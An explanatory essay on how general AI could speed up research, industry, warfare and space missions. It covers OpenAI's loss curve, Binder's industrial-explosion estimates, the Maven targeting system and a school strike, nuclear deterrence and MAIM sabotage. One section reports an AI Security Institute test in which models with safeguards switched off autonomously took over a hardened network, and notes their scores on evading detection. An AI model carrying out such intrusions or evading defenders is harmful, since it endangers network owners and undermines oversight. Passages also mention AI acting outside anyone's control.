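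How much this slows an explosion depends on how much AI progress comes from open-ended research, which may be less than researchers tend to think. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's published methods and each year's public training text, in every combination. Between 2019 and 2025, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. By that measure, about two-thirds of the doublings in efficiency came from text. A machine can score a way of filtering text by training a small model on the result, and choosing training data is one of the areas TasteVal covers. But Patel and Han's models were tiny by current standards, and new methods may matter more in large ones.

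### The sudden drop in OpenAI's loss

All these experiments test the ability to do research. In November 2026 OpenAI released figures on how fast its models have actually improved, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Pachocki, 2026).

The first stage of training, called pretraining, teaches a model to predict the next token in a text. The model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If p is always one half, the loss is about 0.69. Perplexity expresses the loss as a number of equally likely options, which in this example is two. Lower values of both mean better predictions.

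In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed for METR the figures on 13 models since GPT-3.5. The models were tested on code from OpenAI's own files that the company had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second.

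Other things besides an intelligence explosion would also produce a bend like this. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed for two years to make its pretraining runs larger. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the time of the bend as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, human researchers built up a backlog of improvements, and OpenAI applied them all together once it could train bigger models. gw presents this as the explanation that others have to improve on, without claiming that it is certainly right.

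The dates support gw, at least for the start of the bend. A large training run takes three or four months by outside estimates, so OpenAI must have designed the early-2026 models in 2025. The best public models of late 2025 were still poor at choosing experiments. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a multiplier of only 0.14 on the four TasteVal problems for which Jaffe and Sherburn give a separate figure. OpenAI may have had better models in private, and AI help with programming was already useful, but machines with good research judgement probably didn't cause the initial drop, though they could be contributing to the more recent part of the bend.

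Loss also leaves out a large part of what makes models capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and stressed that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

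Broad capability indices show no bend to match the one in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers offered a hypothesis on 5 December that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which would affect the indices but not the loss.

The indices did accelerate earlier, but that may also have an ordinary explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Many people credit coding agents for Anthropic's acceleration, but the agents of 2024 were too weak to have caused OpenAI's. If each company sped up once, the likelier cause is that each began large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic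 later than OpenAI.

The next year of data should help to distinguish these explanations. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, its loss should soon fall more slowly again. If AI research is driving the fall, the loss should keep falling as fast or faster, even when the supply of chips grows no faster than before. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI making some of the discoveries.

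## Could they build their own factories, and what would that do to the economy?

Machines cannot yet build their own factories without people. Robots weld cars and help assemble other robots, but people still design, build and repair the plants and bring in the parts. Published estimates suggest that if AI and robots took over all of this work, the industrial system could double in size about once a year. Economists disagree about what that would do to incomes, mostly because they disagree about whether some essential work would always need people.

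### The industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe how such growth could start. At first, human workers would follow directions from AI systems that can do all the thinking. A novice electrician with a camera and an earpiece could get expert instructions at every step, and every factory could copy the methods of the best one. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.

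Robots then replace the workers. Once robots also build more robots, and the factories that make them, the number of people no longer limits growth. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with today's physical technology, the robots and factories could build a copy of themselves in about a year. Much later, machines on the scale of molecules might copy themselves in days or weeks.

All of this assumes that AI has already automated mental work. The tenfold gain also looks optimistic, because a welder with perfect instructions still needs steel, and a steel mill takes years to build. Nobody has made anything like the molecular machines.

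The one-year estimate has better support. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He started from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Aluminium smelters, for instance, buy machinery from companies that buy aluminium. He added the robots and computers that would replace each industry's workers, then calculated how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it made. The method comes from John von Neumann, who also studied self-copying machines.

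In one of the main cases in Binder's longer study, *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, plant grows at a rate of 0.788 a year, so $1 million worth of plant adds new plant at a rate of $788,000 a year. The stock of plant doubles in (ln 2)/0.788 years, or about ten and a half months. If people consumed half of the output, doubling would take about 21 months, and if they consumed four-fifths, it would take more than four years.

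A robot that costs $30,000 and does $30-an-hour work around the clock pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. The economy takes much longer to double because every robot also needs a building, tools, materials and electricity, which cost far more than the robot. For the same reason, making robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time only to a little over two years, even with factories working today's hours. Choosing production methods for speed, such as using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, would shorten the doubling time to four to eight months, according to *The AI industrial explosion part 3*.

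Binder treats the industry of an entire country as the self-copying machine, so the machine can make nearly everything it needs to copy itself. But the calculation assumes an AI that can do any job at a competitive price, and Binder says current systems are not close to that.

### Robots, chips and electricity in 2026

Estimates of how many humanoid robots manufacturers shipped in the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 to more than 40,000. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two research firms' worldwide estimates, 19,100 and more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's figure of more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that a third firm, IDC, counted nearly 25,000, up 432% in a year. The highest figure comes from the head of another Chinese industry body,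 according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026). Despite these differences, the sources agree that shipments are growing fast and that China makes nearly all the robots.

Morgan Stanley expects China to ship 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026, up from its earlier forecast of 28,000 (Liao (2026), in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). Binder's build-out needs tens of millions within a few years. Going from 50,000 a year to 10 million takes almost eight doublings, which would take a little over three years at the growth rate IDC reports. But industries rarely keep growing that fast once they are no longer tiny. Many of the robots in factories are also still being trialed.

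Factories rely far more on ordinary robot arms. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024. The Japanese company FANUC has used robots to build robots since 2001, sometimes for weeks without anyone on the factory floor, but it buys the chips and raw materials from suppliers.

Chips are probably the hardest part to multiply. The nine-month doubling in the computing power of new AI chips comes partly from better designs, and new plants take longer than nine months to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, started building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production at the end of 2024. Such plants also need machines that print tiny circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines, and it ships a few dozen a year.

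Binder doubts that chips would slow growth, since they make up a small share of the capital that industry needs. Commenters on *The AI industrial explosion part 1* replied that chipmaking is so complex that more money may not expand it quickly. They are right that a part can make up a small share of the cost and still take a long time to make. One of them suggested that manufacturers could expand production of older types of chip much more easily, which could partly solve the problem.

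Electricity generation would also be slow to expand. In Binder's model of the transition, it doubles in about four years and then again in two. World generation has recently grown by about 4% a year, a rate at which it doubles in 18 years. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026), the computing equipment at Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September, has a power capacity of 946 megawatts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor.

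Minerals seem less of a problem. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings, as companies moved to poorer ores. Mining is only about 1% of US output, so this would barely slow growth. Oil is the exception, because building an economy four times as large with present methods would use up most of what remains. Switching to solar power, batteries and nuclear plants would push the doubling time closer to two years.

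Permits and neighbours could also slow construction. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents worry about electricity bills and about water and air pollution. Binder replies that if one state refuses the machines, builders will move to the next, and that no country could safely let its rivals get far ahead. There is some historical support for this. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out anyway. Local opposition is therefore more likely to delay an industrial explosion than to prevent one, although a delay matters a lot if good sites near power lines are already scarce.

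### The case for explosive growth

Today, an owner who builds a second factory has to find a second set of workers. If machines can do those jobs, the owner can buy more of everything the factory needs. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that this would remove the main limit on growth. They call growth explosive if world output rises by at least 30% a year, which doubles it about every two years and eight months.

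A bigger economy can also pay for more research, which makes each machine more productive. Suppose that doubling all the machines, including those that replace workers, multiplies output by 2^d. Growth then keeps accelerating if

d + λ/β > 1,

where λ/β is the measure of research returns from the argument about better software. For the US economy as a whole it is only about 0.32, far below the central estimate of 1.2 for AI software. Even so, d need only exceed 0.68, which means that doubling the machines has to raise output by about 60%. If a second identical factory produces as much as the first, d is 1 and the condition holds easily.

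Explosive growth does not even require new ideas if computing is cheap enough. In a simpler model, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth exceeds 30% a year if

c < s^(10/7) × $150,000,

where c is the cost of hardware that can do one worker's job and s is the share of output that people invest. They put c at about $15,000, using 2023 prices and a middling estimate of how much computing a human brain does. Investing 20% of output would then be just enough. If the brain does ten times as much computing, c is $150,000 and people would have to invest everything they produced. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robot bodies, so it fits office work better than building sites.

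Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation and shortages of land and energy. They thought most were unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but took them seriously enough to put the odds of it this century at about even. China has sustained growth of around 10% a year, so 30% would be far above anything on record, though perhaps not absurd.

### The case from weak links

A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did in 1800, while a factory worker produces far more. Musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with factory pay, or few people would become musicians, so concerts get more expensive compared with manufactured goods. The economist William Baumol described this "cost disease" in the 1960s. Because of it, the parts of the economy that improve fastest tend to shrink as a share of spending, with agriculture the clearest case.

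Aghion, Jones and Jones conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may be limited by weak links, tasks that are essential but hard to improve. Similarly, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, and better engines would not have saved it.

How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between one task and another. Suppose that an economy has two kinds of task, each using half of its workers and machines, and that σ is 0.5. If people and machines do a units of the first kind and b units of the second, output Y is given by

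1/Y = ½ × 1/a + ½ × 1/b.

If a and b are both 100, Y is 100. If machines can then do the first kind of task in unlimited amounts, 1/a falls to zero and Y rises to 200. Output only doubles, because b has not changed.

This result follows from a formula in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), and it leaves everyone who did the first kind of task with nothing to do. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, the freed workers and equipment can move to the second kind, so b rises to 200 and output to 400. The table shows how many times larger output becomes in each case.

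| σ | Half of tasks automated, nobody moves | Half, everyone moves | Nine-tenths, nobody moves | Nine-tenths, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 16 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

These figures are upper limits, since no real machine is infinitely productive. They vary so widely that much of the disagreement about AI and growth comes from people assuming different cells of the table. Workers' ability to change jobs lies between the two extremes and shifts with time, since an office worker can't become an electrician overnight but might in a few years.

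Nobody has measured σ well either. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates from 0.45 to 0.87, but those are estimates of how easily machines replace workers, not of how easily one task makes up for another.

Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited automation of all the work people do at computers, about a third of the economy, would raise US output by only 18%, assuming that nobody moves. Past advances in computing are a precedent for this seemingly small effect. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) quotes Jones's remark that the computer on your desk is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but you are not 100 million times more productive.

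Automation can still speed up growth as it spreads to new tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulated this with a model in which automation also helps produce ideas. If machines keep improving at the rate typical of American business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

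Their history of automation relies on a shaky measurement, which they call heroic. They asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people have improved at their tasks would shrink from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Critics object more to the assumed pace of future automation. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti consider. Binder argues that even the remaining human tasks would not limit growth for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. This assumes people can learn the last task, but it holds even if σ is zero, meaning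 that no task can substitute for another.

The two sides are also partly measuring different things. Binder counts physical output, such as steel and machines, and says the result doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters. Jones and Tonetti count income, and the services of doctors and babysitters make up a growing share of it as steel gets cheaper. Steel production could therefore double every year while measured income grew much more slowly. The underlying disagreement is whether machines will ever do all the essential work. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* argues that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics.

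One commenter there asked who would buy all these goods, since nobody wants a new car every other day. The objection carries little weight for the first few doublings, because Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. After that, growth would depend on whether the machines' owners wanted something as large as an arms race or a city in space.

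### Wages and ownership

Weak links are good for workers as long as people can do those tasks. In an example by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year until people have almost none left. Workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, because automated goods have become so cheap that most spending goes to the few things people still make.

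In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, if machines can never do the last 3% of tasks, nearly all income eventually goes to the people who do them, but if machines can do everything, all of it goes to the owners of machines. These are averages, though, and workers would fare very differently. An electrician may do very well because machines can't do the job, while a translator who can't retrain gains nothing.

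In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what happens when computing can do every kind of valuable work. A person's wage then moves towards the cost of the computing that could do the same job. If that cost is $5 an hour, an employer has little reason to pay $30. People might keep some jobs that growth doesn't depend on, and their wages need not fall to zero. But labour's share of income shrinks towards zero, because the supply of computing keeps growing while the supply of workers doesn't.

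Wages could rise before they fell. Binder expects an investment boom in which companies compete for construction and factory workers to build the first automated plants. Someone who lost an office job might find better-paid work on a building site for a few years.

If most income goes to owners, most people would get little of the gain directly without new taxes or wider ownership, because the wealthiest tenth of American households hold around 90% of the shares that households own. Binder compares a fully automated country to a petrostate, whose rulers can ignore the public because their money comes from oil. Oil wealth doesn't always lead to this. Norway's government puts its oil money into a fund that belongs to the public. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, and its government still depended on its citizens for taxes.

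### Growth and profits so far

Economic figures show no sign of explosive growth. US labour productivity grew by roughly 2 to 3% a year in 2024 and 2025, no faster than during the internet boom around 2000. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on their operating profit, no more than in the previous survey.

Suppliers of scarce equipment have done much better. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, increased its net profit from $4.4 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to about $73 billion two years later. This fits the theory of weak links, in which the input in short supply commands a high price.

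Modest growth today doesn't refute either side. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, the economy looks almost the same for about 75 years whether or not machines eventually do everything. Binder's explosion begins only once AI can do any job. Today's growth does count against the faster simulation, at least so far, because that simulation starts with growth of about 4% a year.

If Binder is right, the first signs will probably be higher prices. Investors rushing to build automated factories would bid up machine tools and construction wages, and physical goods would become more expensive for a while, several years before total output doubled.

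## What would change in military science?

General learning machines could speed up the research behind new weapons, help commanders interpret intelligence and plan operations, and steer large numbers of robots in battle. So far AI has changed planning and cyberattack the most. No country has used it to gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival, and doing so would probably remain very difficult unless AI improved much faster than the rival could respond.

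An armed force can install new planning software in weeks, but a new missile takes years to test and build, and a robot army would need a great many factories and chips.

### What armed forces and their laboratories do now

Los Alamos, where Donald Conant called in 1972 for a national effort on machine intelligence, now has something like the machine he wanted. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer there, for scientists at the three US nuclear weapons laboratories to use. Much of their work is secret, so outsiders can't tell how much the model has sped it up.

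DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had an AI pilot fly a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a human pilot in 2023. In 2025 it held the final of a contest for systems that find and repair flaws in widely used software. The finalists' systems found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. In December 2025 the defence department introduced GenAI.mil, a platform of AI tools for its employees' everyday work, according to an article in Foreign Affairs.

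Mass production has gone furthest with small drones. Ukraine made about two million in 2024, but human pilots steered most of them. A brigade with 200 pilots who each fly one drone can have only 200 in the air at once. If the drones steered themselves, the brigade could fly as many as it had.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The best-known AI system for wartime planning is Maven, from the software company Palantir, which helps military staff combine intelligence and choose targets. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

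One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. But the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). So the public record doesn't show whether AI suggested the school as a target, or whether people working from the same old information would have made the same mistake without AI.

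A system's speed alone doesn't make it impossible for people to check its targets. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which 21 analysts on duty around the clock could manage in a day. But the check is useful only if the analysts have better information than the system. If they look at the same old photograph, they will approve the same wrong target, and a faster system will produce more such targets every day.

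### What is a six-month lead worth?

If AI made weapons research ten times as fast, a country with a six-month lead would have designs that would take its rival five years to reach at the old pace. This is the simplest argument that a small lead in AI could be decisive.

But a new design gives a military advantage only once the weapon is built and in use. Suppose a new weapon takes ten years: four for research and six for testing, production, training and working out how to use it. Research at ten times the speed cuts the total only to 6.4 years. A rival following the same path six months behind gets the weapon six months later, even though six months of research at that speed equals five years at the old speed. In those six months, a factory that makes 100 a year delivers 50. The lead is decisive only if those 50 are enough to win and the leader is willing to use them at once.

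Software is different, because a country can copy a new cyberweapon onto any number of computers in hours. A six-month lead is plenty of time to use it. The lead may also grow if the leading country's machines help it build better machines faster.

Jim Mitre of RAND, a US research organisation that advises the government, described five security problems to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 (Mitre 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). The first is a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to strike back. The second is a slower shift in the balance of power as armed forces adopt AI. The other three are that AI might coach non-experts in making dangerous weapons, that it might act outside anyone's control, and that the race to build it might itself start a war.

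Mitre also asked what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million top programmers. Chips would hardly be an obstacle, since by Li and Bye's lowest estimate the newest AI hardware could run 33 million agents.

To explain why change might be slower, Mitre pointed to past military innovations, where adopting a technology well mattered more than inventing it. Britain was the first country to use tanks in battle, in 1916. Germany defeated France in 1940, although France had at least as many tanks, largely because the German army had put radios in its tanks and trained the crews to move fast and fight together. An army whose officers distrust their AI, or trust it too much, could similarly waste a large technical lead.

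### The December 2026 cyber test

The best recent evidence on cyberattack is the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had taken over the institute's hardest test network without human help. The network, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive research. It has strong security controls, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. No model had taken over the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

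*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. The five hours in the headline presumably refers to an unusually fast run, because *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours. The median cost was $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

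The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get them to do. Zorz lists other conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security staff or AI defenders were watching the network. One Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation. The software lacked the latest updates, and a setup error gave the models better initial access than the institute had intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users, unlike most companies' networks.

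The absence of defenders may matter most, because an attack that lasts most of two days gives a security team time to notice it. The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on evading detection, compared with Sol's 51%. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

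Even so, the improvement since April is very large. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability "Critical" if, for example, the model can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. Before releasing Astra, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. A government could also afford to make many attempts. At $168 each, 10,000 would cost about $1.7 million, which is less than the price of many single missiles.

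### Does more effort favour attack or defence?

Defenders can use the same models, so cheap machine labour need not help attackers overall. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that when both sides put in more effort, the increase can help the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, if two small armies face each other across a long border, the defender leaves gaps that an invader can slip through. If both armies grow enough, the defender can fill those gaps.

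Software can follow the same pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds a share p of them, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can then use 100 × p × (1 − p) flaws. If the repairs reach only half of the computers that run the program, the flaws the defender finds stay open on the other half. The last column shows the number of flaws open on an average computer in that case.

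| Share each side finds | Usable flaws, all computers repaired | Usable flaws, half repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

Very capable AI makes the program almost safe when repairs reach every computer, but better AI keeps helping the attacker when they reach only half. The balance between attackers and defenders in cyberspace may therefore depend less on how capable the models are than on how quickly hospitals, power companies and armies install updates.

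The defender is worse off when the attacker is better at finding flaws. If the attacker finds 99 of every 100 flaws and the defender finds only half, about 50 stay open to attack even if the defender repairs every flaw it finds. Such a lead may not last long. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Defenders therefore have roughly that long to use a new closed model before anyone can download one as good, although developers may have stronger unreleased models.

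### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

More defence doesn't help much against nuclear weapons, because a few that get through can destroy several cities. Such weapons have therefore protected even weak countries from much stronger ones. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength, but they have had little success making it do anything it strongly opposes.

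Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made this comparison in a 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast on global problems. He and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, had written a *Foreign Affairs* article on whether AI will end mutual assured destruction, in which neither side dares attack because the other could still destroy it. A country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack is called its second strike. An attacker could try to remove it by destroying every enemy weapon at once, cutting enemy leaders off from their forces, or shooting down any missiles that survived.

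Winter-Levy and Lalwani think all three would remain very hard. Seawater blocks radar, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single submarine could be disastrous. China and Russia also move missiles around on lorries. They can hide the lorries in tunnels or under netting, build decoys and drive faster, all without advanced AI.

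Cutting communications might not be enough either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a missile defence system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

Destroying all of a country's weapons is hard partly because small chances of failure add up. If a country has 300 weapons and an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one, three survive on average, and the chance that none survives is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 99.9% that chance rises to 74%, which still leaves about one chance in four of retaliation. A single error, such as the AI failing to recognize a type of decoy, could also save many weapons at once, and the attacker can't check for such errors by rehearsing on the real targets.

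Some strategists think a partial success would still be valuable, because three surviving weapons would do far less damage than 300. Winter-Levy says US policy has long taken this view, but most academic theorists reject it. They doubt any leader would see the loss of several cities as a victory.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the real protection for nuclear forces has been the cost of countering them. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defending side runs out of money first. He expects that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford fleets of satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space.

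Pimpale's numbers don't quite support the conclusion that AI would let missile defence win. He shows defence winning when interceptors cost $100,000, a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would only bring their cost level with that of the missiles, and cheap decoys would then give the advantage back to the attacker. Free engineering alone wouldn't achieve even a tenfold cut. At the two rocket companies he examines, production accounts for 31 to 51% of spending, so if AI did all the research and office work for nothing, the total would fall by a factor of only two to three. Production would also have to become much cheaper, which may be possible because part of the price of components is also engineering and paperwork.

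Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that very fast progress in AI could change their conclusion. A rival would see thousands of new satellites going up and have time to respond, but it might not notice if the leader's software suddenly became much better at finding launchers in pictures from existing satellites. Such a software improvement is the most worrying case because it needs no new factories and suits AI well. Even then, armed forces would take time to test the system, and a president would have to risk the country's survival on the system being right.

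Deterrence could survive and still become more dangerous. A country that fears for its missiles may build more of them, prepare to launch them at the first warning, or let junior officers order a launch. Each of these steps makes a surprise attack less likely to succeed and an accident more likely. A false alarm from an AI warning system would then be especially dangerous. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* says that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but not enough, because governments haven't agreed on what that means or how to enforce it.

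According to a commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, the winner of the AI race won't rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives, and everyone will be in danger if it doesn't, because countries will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a country that builds superintelligence will threaten its rivals if it controls the system and everyone if it loses control. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Because either outcome gives other countries a reason to stop the project, they expect rivals to act before it succeeds, by anything from secretly sabotaging a training run to bombing a data centre.

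"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and argues that it already exists. To make the standoff less dangerous, the paper recommends that governments say in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside to avoid panic. It also recommends tight control of AI chips and model weights to keep both away from terrorists.

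The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues objected that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. A country loses its project whether it gives the project up or rivals sabotage it, so it may as well try. Suppose success is worth 100 and sabotage works 90% of the time. Trying is worth 10 on average, and giving up is worth nothing. The threat deters only if being sabotaged leaves the country at least about 11 worse off than stopping would (0.9 × 11 ≈ 10).

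Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat would still slow a determined country down by forcing it to spend heavily on protecting its project. They add that MAIM works by stopping the project, not by punishing it afterwards. This is a fair answer, but it makes MAIM depend on sabotage succeeding, perhaps repeatedly. Bombing a data centre does not destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere, so sabotage has to come before the dangerous model exists, when rivals know least about it.

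Other critics doubt that rivals would see the danger in time. David Abecassis argues that self-improving AI might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say it would take months to years. Jason Ross Arnold points out that countries can't easily observe one another's progress, so a sudden leap in ability could surprise them. Rehman and his colleagues warn that a country with poor intelligence about its rivals might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both risks but attribute them to the race, which they say would be just as dangerous without their proposal. They are right that governments were always likely to consider sabotage. Publicly accepting it as normal could still make an attack more likely, especially while nobody has agreed on what would justify one.

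I. J. Good thought in 1962 that there should eventually be only one great machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he expected the machines to hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to join together. He called this a possible route to world government.

Linking two models is now easy, although the leading ones belong to private companies, not governments. But Good left it to the machines to decide whether to merge. A government whose AI merged with a rival's would probably conclude that it had lost control of its AI, and Good gave no reason why machines built to serve opposing governments would want to merge. In the closest current proposal, which is much more modest, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that AI could help inspect data centres so that each country could check what the other was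 building.

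## What would change in the space programme?

General learning machines could make many of the decisions that people on Earth now make for distant spacecraft. If they could also build copies of themselves from local rock, the size of a mission would no longer depend on how much a rocket can lift. The first change has begun, as an AI model has planned two short drives for a rover on Mars, but nobody has yet built a machine on the Moon from lunar soil.

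### Why space suits such machines

Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres away, according to *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). A radio signal takes twelve and a half minutes to travel that far. A driver on Earth who sees a rover heading for a ditch is seeing where it was twelve and a half minutes ago, and the order to stop takes just as long to arrive. A signal from Saturn takes about 80 minutes. A signal from the Moon takes 1.3 seconds, so people on Earth can steer machines there, and a lunar factory could start work without very intelligent machines.

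Sending people instead of machines is expensive. An astronaut needs roughly 5 kilograms of food, water and oxygen a day, or 4.5 tonnes for a 900-day trip to Mars and back, unless the ship recycles some of it. Astrobotic, an American company, has advertised delivery to the Moon's surface at $1.2 million a kilogram. At that price, delivering a 100-tonne factory would cost $120 billion. Larger landers should be far cheaper, but even at a hundredth of the price, a factory that built a copy of itself would save $1.2 billion in transport.

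### The 1980 summer study

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study brought eighteen educators and fifteen of the agency's engineers to the University of Santa Clara in California to consider how AI and robots might help space missions over the next 25 to 50 years (Freitas, 1981, *Report On The NASA/ASEE 1980 Summer Study On Advanced Automation*). They worked on four projects: a satellite system for observing the Earth, a machine explorer, a factory in space, and a lunar factory that could copy itself.

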